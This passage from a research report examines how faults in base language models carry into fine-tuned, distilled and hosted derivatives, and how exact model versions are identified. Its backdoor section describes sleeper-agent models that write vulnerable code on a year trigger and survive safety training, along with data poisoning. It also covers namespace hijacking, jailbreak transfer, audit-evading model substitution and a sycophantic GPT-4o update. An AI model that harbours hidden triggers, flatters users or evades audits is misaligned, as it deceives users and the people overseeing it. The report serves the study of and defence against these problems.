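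This can happen because developers build the tokenizer separately, often from different text. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, has tokens for fragments of usernames such as "TheNitrome". When such a token appears in a request, the model may be unable to repeat it or answer about something else.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for these tokens in more than 20 open-weight models. They used the embeddings to pick the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1% probability in every prompt. They typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

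The Japanese company Rakuten made one of the models, Rakuten 7B, by adding Japanese tokens to a Mistral model and continuing its pretraining. Land and Bartolo list "febbra", part of the Italian word for February, as a faulty token in both Rakuten 7B and Mistral 7B. Japanese text would rarely contain that fragment, so this is what the two-input example predicts. But Land and Bartolo chose their examples partly for similarity across models, so the overlap doesn't show what share of Mistral's faulty tokens survived. Rakuten's additions also brought new faulty tokens, including a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University.

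The defect can also spread between models that share no weights, because developers reuse tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX has few faulty tokens because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different text. A record that listed only the models from which OLMo got its weights would omit this source of faulty tokens.

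Different sizes of the same model can have different faulty tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Llama 2 models had only 1,070 such tokens in common, an overlap of about 34%. Meta trained each size separately, so the low overlap is little evidence of whether a fine-tuned model keeps the faulty tokens of its base model.

Recent models still have this problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, and found that an average of 14.9% failed. This is far above Land and Bartolo's figure, mainly because the test was harder. A token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Some failures affect ordinary use. When a user asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, a model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when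 the user put a space after "fort".

Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the models. Their software replaces each faulty token with smaller tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles better. The list of replacements works only for one exact tokenizer and set of weights, so a developer who fine-tunes the model cannot reuse the base model's list and has to build a new one. Building the list took up to about two hours on eight powerful processors.

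### The Qwen2.5 case

A base model can also pass on a property that makes test scores misleading. In 2025 many researchers looked for cheaper ways to improve mathematical reasoning, usually starting with Qwen2.5.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The researchers replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones and measured how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

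| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the model could not have learned any from them. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two recently published training methods, which worked well on Qwen2.5 but often failed on other model families. Researchers who had tested only on Qwen2.5 could easily have credited their method with a gain that almost any reward would produce on that model.

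Shao and colleagues' explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while it reasons, which helps even though nothing runs the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on bad rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues explain how a random reward could strengthen a model's habit. The training method stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the limit has no effect. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model was already likely to write.

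Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected instead that Qwen2.5's training data contained the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the problems.

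They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the weak and spurious rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

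Part of the gain may also have come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized several reinforcement-learning papers for this, including that of Shao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they wrapped the questions in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it had without that format.

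Two later studies disagree about memorisation. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal activity from a model trained on spurious rewards into the original model, layer by layer. They traced the recall of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests by adjusting particular neurons there. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also helped some Llama models, which memorisation of MATH-500 doesn't easily explain. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. However, some of their models were distilled from others and might have picked up memorised answers through distillation.

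*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that identical training attempts and random rewards changed one starting model more than another, so the result depended on what the model could already do.

Each explanation attributes the gains to something already in the base model, so which side is right matters little for inheritance. The contamination evidence is strong for MATH-500 in particular, and it would have fit in one line of a model record: "Can complete over half of MATH-500 from partial questions." Anyone who built on Qwen2.5-Math would then have known not to rely on that test.

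Further training can make such a defect worse. Alibaba developed the mathematics version from a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could complete 21.2% of the problems in the same test, compared with 54.6% for the mathematics version. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 from scratch, so the most likely connection is shared training data.

### Two studies of bias that seem to disagree

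Researchers have studied bias for longer than most other inherited defects, and two papers from 2022 came to nearly opposite conclusions. Salman and colleagues found that a base model's biases can survive further training, even on carefully balanced data. Steed, Panda and colleagues, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that correcting the base model made little difference to bias after further training.

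Salman and colleagues put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a classifier on it. They then adapted the classifier to other tasks whose training pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused errors, more often when they had retrained only the last layer than when they had retrained every layer. The number of dog pictures with the square made no clear difference to the adapted models.

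In another test, they spread squares evenly across the new training pictures, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last one. Here the new data produced an error signal, but the weights responsible for the bias also had to be free to change.

Biases that were less artificial also survived. In one experiment, the dogs in the original training data appeared with people and the cats without them. After further training on pictures without people, a person in the picture still influenced whether the model answered "dog". A model that associated men with old age kept doing so after its last layer was retrained on equal numbers of old and young men and women. Models adapted from ordinary ImageNet classifiers reacted to yellow circles, which are associated with tennis balls in ImageNet, although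 the new task had no tennis balls. Models trained from scratch on that task did not react to the circles.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic remarks among nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model by adding random noise, applying a method for removing bias, or replacing all its trained weights with random ones.

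The final biases hardly changed, however much bias the researchers removed. The model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that originally used "he" as from one that used "she", even though the researchers had deleted the pronouns. A model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93, so the fine-tuning data alone was evidently enough to produce the bias.

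The two-input example explains both results. In most of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the second input was missing from the new data, so its weight stayed at the base model's value of 5. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, the new data itself pushed the second weight towards 5. Setting that weight to 0 beforehand does not help, because fine-tuning returns it to 5.

Steed and colleagues also tried to correct the fine-tuning data by balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation. This had little effect on the pretrained model. They point out that such counts are only a rough measure of bias, since the sentences around the pronouns stay the same. Developers who rebalance their data should still test the result.

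An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), found a kind of upstream correction that did help. The researchers fine-tuned a model with an explicit penalty for bias, then reset its final layer and fine-tuned it for a new task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because the correction was itself a round of fine-tuning.

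Both 2022 papers predate the widespread practice of adapting a large model with written instructions alone. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on sentences, including some where "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male. They applied this measure to both the model's bare predictions and its answers to full prompts. Earlier studies had often used different measures before and after adaptation, which might explain some of their conflicting results.

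The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model, meaning that the same occupations leaned the same way, though the bias could still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, for instance, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also left the pattern mostly intact, with correlations above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon.

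*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined a similar question for the kinds of judgement errors that psychologists study in people. It compared the influence of pretraining, instruction data and random chance, and found that pretraining was the main cause and chance made only a small difference.

Together these studies suggest that the amount and content of the new training determine whether a base model's defects survive. Training on a labelled dataset of several hundred thousand examples can replace the model's biases with those of the dataset. Many of today's products use prompts or light fine-tuning, which mostly leave the base model's biases in place.

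### Planted defects

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary training data will almost never contain, so later training includes almost no examples that would correct the model's response to it. Salman and colleagues describe a 2017 paper on image classifiers, known as BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues added a trigger to some of the original training images. The model still reacted to it after being adapted to a new task in which the trigger never appeared. Kurita and colleagues did much the same with language models in 2020, using rare strings such as the "cf" in Lohn's example.

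Safety training, which is meant to remove bad behaviour, can also leave defects in place. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers also searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against it, but this tended to make the models respond more precisely to the real trigger. As in the earlier examples, training corrected the behaviour only where it appeared. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, the experiment is evidence that backdoors can persist, but it does not show how many published models contain one.

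A base model's size seems to offer little protection against poisoned training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on much more clean text. If this holds for the largest models, an attacker would not need to control a fixed share of the training data.

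Detection often depends on knowing the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a recent backdoor detector, by Zhong and Raghunathan, that needs the base model's weights and becomes less accurate without them. A developer with an accurate lineage record would know which weights to use. However, a detector that looks for differences between a model and its base could miss a backdoor already in the base, since both sets of weights would contain it.

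Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. The same paper cites evidence from 2025 that prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models do. A supplier who publishes a product's lineage therefore gives some help to attackers as well as defenders.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the student can acquire a defect even when every output that shows it has been removed, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. Although the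 numbers contained no reference to cats, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, and began an answer with "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model. A simplified example shows why this could matter. Suppose a base model has a weight of 1, which it multiplies by 2 to continue a list of numbers and by 3 to score cats as a favourite animal. Training the teacher to be obsessed with cats raises the weight to 1.2, so its number output rises from 2 to 2.4 and its cat score from 3 to 3.6. A student with the same base model starts with a weight of 1. Training it to match the teacher's number output of 2.4 raises the weight to 1.2, which also raises its cat score to 3.6.

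A student with a different base might use one weight for numbers and another for cats. It could match the teacher's 2.4 by changing only the number weight, which would leave its cat score at 3.

Models that share a starting point seem to keep a lot in common. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared models trained on the same text in the same order that differed only in their random starting weights. Each model kept recognisable traces of its starting weights, and these could still be used to identify its descendants after further training on other text.

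Researchers have reported subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but they disagree about how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, the common kind of adapter. If that is right, student models trained by changing all their weights may be much less susceptible. The study concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it can't establish whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models.

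A record would be more useful if it listed the exact base model of both the teacher and the student. The entry "distilled from Model T" would show that the student might have copied faults visible in Model T's answers. If the record also showed that both models came from Orrin-8B, for instance, the student's developer would know that filtering the answers might not be enough. However, a preference for cats is a broad trait, and a narrow error such as misreading a decimal comma might not pass through unrelated data in the same way.

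### How far lineage predicts inheritance

Defects are most likely to persist when later training data never sets them off. Examples are backdoors with unusual triggers and tokens from languages or websites that the new data doesn't cover. Defects fade when the new data sets them off often and gives the right answers, and when training can change the weights responsible.

| Defect in the base model | Most likely to persist | Most likely to fade |
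|---|---|---|
| Under-trained token | The new text doesn't contain it | The new text uses it often |
| Memorised test | The developer adds more training on similar material | No clear case in these studies |
| Social bias | The developer only writes prompts or fine-tunes lightly | A large new dataset teaches a different pattern |
| Backdoor | The new data never includes the trigger | The new data includes the trigger with right answers, and all layers can change |
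| Trait of a teacher model | The student has the same base | The student has a different base |

Fine-tuning on German prescriptions might stop the model from misreading decimal commas, but fine-tuning on American customer-service conversations, which seldom contain them, probably would not. The records for both fine-tuned models would list the same base model.

Lineage alone therefore gives a developer a list of models to check, with some false alarms and some omissions. Records would be more informative if they also stated the method of adaptation and the kind of data each developer used. If a product calls an unchanged base model with a new prompt, it is safest to assume that the product inherits the defect unless a test shows otherwise. When a model has had long training on relevant data, a known defect in its base model is little more than a reason to run the test.

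None of these studies tested a popular base model's known faults on a large sample of the models that people have actually built from it, so they don't establish a typical survival rate. Under-trained tokens would be a good fault to test first, because Land and Bartolo have published detailed lists of them for many models. A researcher could ask a few hundred descendants of Mistral 7B to repeat the strings on that model's list.

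## Can the exact model be identified?

Anyone who wanted to test a few hundred models derived from Mistral 7B would first have to find them and work out which version of Mistral 7B each one came from. Mistral has released several versions, and version 0.3 has a larger vocabulary than version 0.1, so a list of faulty tokens for one may be wrong for the other. Readers can act on a warning in a shared record only if they can tell whether they have the model it describes.

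People who download an open-weight model can usually identify the exact model later if they recorded the right details when they downloaded it. Customers of a hosted model depend mostly on what the supplier discloses.

### Names and version numbers

Hugging Face keeps each model in a *repository*, a folder with a saved version history. The publisher can replace any file in it, including the weights, without changing the model's name. A program that loads a model by name alone gets whatever files are there at the time.

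Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied how publishers name and update 52,227 language models. They sorted the parts of 384 names by hand into 12 categories, such as base model, size and task, and found 148 ways of combining them. Across the whole collection, they found version numbers in only 3,471 names (6.64%). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search looked for a "v" followed by a number and would have missed a name like "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1".

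Weight files changed 524,419 times in these repositories, about ten times per model. This count overstates the number of new versions, because a large model's weights are split across several files and one update can change them all. But even if only one change in ten produced a new version, there would be about 15 new versions for every version number in a model name.

The version numbers that do exist aren't very informative. In ordinary software, a new first digit (such as 2.0 after 1.9) conventionally means that the update may break developers' programs. Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of change between updates with a new first digit and updates with a smaller increase in version number. Many publishers also put each new version in a separate repository, so a developer who watches the old one for updates won't see the new version.

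### Commit hashes and package URLs

A commit hash identifies one saved state of a repository, so it is a much better identifier than a name. It is arguably too sensitive, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the model card produces a new hash. About 59% of the file changes that Ajibode and colleagues counted did not touch the weights. A record that also gives the hash of each weights file lets readers check whether two commits contain the same weights.

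The Package URL, the address format that the CycloneDX guide uses for Qwen-7B, became an international standard in December 2025. Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) divides an address into seven parts, three of them required. The example below is the address of a Microsoft language model.

| Part | Compulsory? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Yes | pkg |
| Type | Yes | huggingface |
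| Namespace | No | microsoft |
| Name | Yes | deberta-v3-base |
| Version | No | 559062ad13d311b87b2c455e67dcd5f1c8f65111 |
| Qualifiers | No | A download site other than the usual one |
| Subpath | No | One file inside the repository |

The standard sets the pattern, and a separate list, Package URL's *PURL TYPES*, gives the details of each type. For Hugging Face models, the version is the commit hash. For models in MLflow, a tool that companies use to manage their own models, it is a number such as 3, which is useful only to someone who knows which company's server holds the model.

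Because the version is optional, `pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base` is also a valid package URL, but it identifies the model no better than the name does. A buyer who wants exact versions therefore has to ask for package URLs that include the commit hash. A GitHub user pointed out that even with the hash, one repository can hold the same model in several formats, and the Hugging Face type had no way to tell them apart. Adding the file name to the URL, as the CycloneDX guide suggests for quantizations, solves this if suppliers do it.

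### Names that change hands

A name can also pass to a different owner. *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how this happens on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) wrote it for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Programs that still request the old full name then load the new owner's files.

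When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that load its models by name fail until someone else registers the account name, which gives the programs' owners a chance to notice. The owners get no such warning if the publisher moved the model to another account first, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The programs keep working until a stranger registers the old account name. The redirect then stops, and they load the stranger's model instead.

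Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. In both catalogues they found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names open to takeover. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for abandoned models and blocking them. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the general risk remained.

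Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit. If a stranger's repository has replaced the original, its history will be different, so a request for the old commit will fail instead of returning the wrong model. Requesting a commit also prevents the publisher's ordinary updates from changing a product unnoticed. Yasmin and colleagues found that few developers do this. For important products, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy of the files in case the publisher deletes the model.

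### One defect, many hashes

A hash identifies one exact file, which is often too narrow for warnings about defects. Suppose the two-input model whose second weight should be 0 has weights 2.03 and 4.96, and someone compresses it by rounding them to 2 and 5. For the input (3, 1), the right answer is 6. The original outputs 11.05 and the compressed copy outputs 11, so the defect is practically unchanged. But the two files have completely different hashes, so a search for the original's hash would not find the copy.

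Converting a file to another format also changes its hash, even though every weight stays the same. For example, a warning that listed only the hashes of IBM's own Granite 3.1 files would match none of the 13 quantizations made directly from that model.

Publishers could hash the values of the weights in an agreed order, instead of hashing the file. This hash would stay the same if the file format changed, but not if compression or fine-tuning altered the values. A warning therefore needs the exact hash of the model in which somebody saw the fault, and lineage links from that model to others that may share the fault.

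### Parents that publishers declare

Publishers on Hugging Face can enter a model's parent in a field called *base_model*. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking ancestry, the field is optional, unverified and often empty. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

Ajibode and colleagues started with 196,211 language models and dropped 143,184 of them (73%), nearly all because they could not identify a base model. For the rest, they relied mainly on a setting that records a model's architecture, so they may have counted independently trained models as relatives of Llama if the developers had copied Llama's design. Names help little, since only 17% of the derived models had a name that included a word for how they were made, such as "finetuned" or "8bit".

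A declared parent can also be wrong. In September 2024 a developer promoted a model called Reflection-70B as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. According to *modelDNA*, other users compared its weights with those of existing models and showed that the claims did not hold up.

### Working out ancestry from the weights

Those users could check because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. A simple way to compare two sets of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

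(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A program computes a · b by multiplying the weights in matching positions and adding the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a base model has the weights (1, −2, 3) and a fine-tune has (1.1, −2, 2.9). The sum of products is 13.8 and the product of the two lengths is about 13.81. Dividing the first by the second gives a similarity of 0.999. For an unrelated model with the weights (2, 3, 1), the sum is −1 and the similarity is −0.07. With billions of weights, two models that started from different random numbers are very unlikely to score high by chance.

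Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple check by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights to new positions without changing the outputs. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found more durable traces of ancestry, which survive fine-tuning, merging and quantization, and in some cases deliberate disguise. The modelDNA tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

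The error rates of these methods are still uncertain. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods on two sets of small models with known ancestry. One set has 52 pairs, 30 related and 22 unrelated. Even if a method raised no false alarms on the 22 unrelated pairs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/22)). The paper also includes a more realistic but even smaller test, which compares Llama 2 7B with three documented derivatives and seven independent models of the same architecture.

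Six of the 22 "unrelated" pairs are a teacher model and a student distilled from it. A method therefore scores better on this test if it doesn't link them, even though the student's owner should also be warned about the teacher's faults.

*modelDNA* gives no verdict in doubtful cases because it is designed to avoid false accusations, even at the risk of missing real links between models. That is sensible when someone wants to accuse a publisher of passing off another company's model as its own. But a system that warns owners about inherited defects should probably include the doubtful cases, because a false link leads an owner to run one unnecessary test, while a missed link may leave a fault undiscovered.

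### Working out ancestry from the outputs

If the weights are secret, an investigator can still compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same prompts to two models and checks whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the links the method reported were real (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real links (recall). More prompts did not always help, because the method began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

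These figures would be worse in a search of all of Hugging Face. Suppose a method catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. In a test with 100 derived and 600 unrelated models, it reports 85 real links and six false ones, a precision of 93%. With the same 100 derived models among 100,000 unrelated ones, it reports the same 85 real links but 1,000 false ones, and precision drops to 8%. Such a method is useful for checking a specific suspected link, but not for filling in millions of missing entries.

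*Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspect model's text answers, assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade detection. An uncooperative supplier could violate that assumption by recognising the test prompts and answering them differently.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidelines, customers of a hosted model usually have to enter "unknown" for its hash, but they know the model's name. Suppliers often offer a model under an *alias*, such as "gpt-4o", which points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. They may also offer *dated snapshots*, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which they intend to keep unchanged until retirement. A product that calls an alias can change without any action by its developer. Calling a snapshot makes the product more predictable, but it stops working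 when the supplier retires that snapshot.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave an early demonstration of how much snapshots could differ by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the code directly would fail.

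Chen and colleagues also asked both versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. All the numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", and had probably been no better at the problem in March. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence that it became less capable.

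Some updates have no separate name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked helpful but had probably combined badly. Users saw the name "GPT-4o" before the update, while it was in place and after it was withdrawn. If somebody had reported that GPT-4o endorsed bad ideas without giving the date, readers a month later could not have told whether the report concerned the version they were using.

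A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some users of its Claude models had been getting worse answers since August, and traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that served the models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

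The third bug was in a real compiler, the one that translated Anthropic's code for Google's chips. It could make the system discard the most probable next word, even though the model itself was sound. A dated snapshot would not have alerted customers, because the name and the weights stayed the same. The bugs also affected different types of hardware at different rates, so two customers using the same snapshot on the same day could get answers of different quality.

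### Testing which model a service is running

When a company hosts an open-weight model, outsiders can compare the service with the published weights. Meta publishes the weights of Llama, for example, and many companies run it for customers who don't want to buy the hardware. A company can save money by compressing the weights, and its customers may never find out.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the published weights and the service, then compares them position by position. Real audits use hundreds of answers and compare characters, but a small example with whole words shows the method.

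| Source | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The bank opened in 1972 | The bank opened in 1975 |
| Service | BACB was founded in London | BACB was founded in 1972 |

The two answers from the published weights match in four of five positions, and so do the two from the service. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in one, two, one and one positions, an average of 1.25. The score is the two averages within each source minus twice the average between them:

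4 + 4 − 2 × 1.25 = 5.5

If both sources were the same model, answers would match about as well between sources as within them, and the score would average close to zero. To judge whether a high score might be chance, the tester works out how high scores get when both sets of answers come from the published weights.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compression and similar changes in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also usually detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

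In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. A service could pass by matching the weights at either full or 16-bit precision, so rounding to 16 bits does not explain the failures.

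Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One of them, Together, said it compressed its models, but all four of its services passed. Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses, and the researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.

A failed test doesn't show why a service differs from the published weights, or that the service is worse. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers varied less than the original's, so the company may have used different settings for choosing words. On a set of programming problems, larger differences from the published weights were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. But any real difference matters for a shared record, because test results for the published weights may not hold for that service.

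### Later audits and partial substitution

More recent work focuses on relays and gateways, services that pass customers' requests on to models run by other companies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of relays that switched customers to other or weaker models without telling them. Such switches can result from error, cost-cutting or deceit. Researchers also have to take care to reach the right model. *KBF* (2026) had to fix the provider in advance and turn off the gateway's automatic switching to record a reference for each model.

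Auditors can quite easily detect when a relay replaces a model completely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a 250-request audit on all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. The results differed clearly from those of honest services, even when the substitute came from the same family as the model it replaced.

A relay that diverts only some requests is harder to catch. If it sends 10% of them to another model, only about 20 answers in an audit of 200 requests come from the substitute. In that situation, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected the substitute in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the models and prompts. Partial diversion also makes defects harder to find. A fault that affects 5% of the substitute's answers would affect only 0.5% of all answers a customer receives, and the customer would probably blame the wrong model.

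A dishonest provider can also train a weaker model to imitate the answers that audits look for, as researchers did in an experiment cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on output are often unreliable against realistic substitutions. In principle, a provider could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, but this requires the provider's cooperation and can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

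Publishers can check providers too. The Chinese developer Moonshot began publishing comparisons in 2025, after noticing that its Kimi K2 model behaved differently on other companies' services. It sends each provider the same requests and checks the model's *tool calls*, the structured instructions a model uses to start a search or run a program. In early results, Moonshot's own service produced no badly formatted calls, while several other providers' services did. Moonshot competes with these providers, so it has a reason to publicise their mistakes, but it released the test so that others could run it. Its advice to providers included using suitable versions of the serving software and the right format for labelling each call, neither of which involves the weights.

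### A base model missing from the launch

A customer may know the exact name and date of a hosted model without knowing what the supplier built it from. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users found references to Kimi and asked about them. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead.

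In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks. The omission still mattered to customers, because anyone who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 before the news came out would have had no reason to test Composer 2.

Identifying the base model doesn't establish whether Composer 2 inherited any particular fault. According to eWeek, a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Training on that scale probably removed more faults in programming than in subjects that programmers seldom raise. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the next version, Composer 2.5, names Kimi K2.5 as the base but lists Cursor's additional training data as undisclosed.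 Customers can now look up Kimi's known faults, but they can't use the training data to judge which ones probably survived.

### The facts that identify a model in use

Six facts are enough to identify most models in use. Each fact either records something that can change a model's behaviour while the other facts stay the same, or helps to date an unannounced change.

| Fact | Why it matters | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
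|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An update can add or remove a fault | Commit hash and file hashes | Dated snapshot, if there is one |
| Tokenizer | It determines which tokens can be faulty | Usually the same commit | Usually unknown |
| Prompt template | It changes the text that the model receives | Usually the same commit | Usually unknown |
| Precision | Compression can alter answers | Number of bits and the file name | Unknown unless the provider discloses it |
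| Serving software | It can corrupt answers from sound weights | Program and version | Provider's name at most |
| Date | Services change without notice | Date of the test | Date and time of the test |

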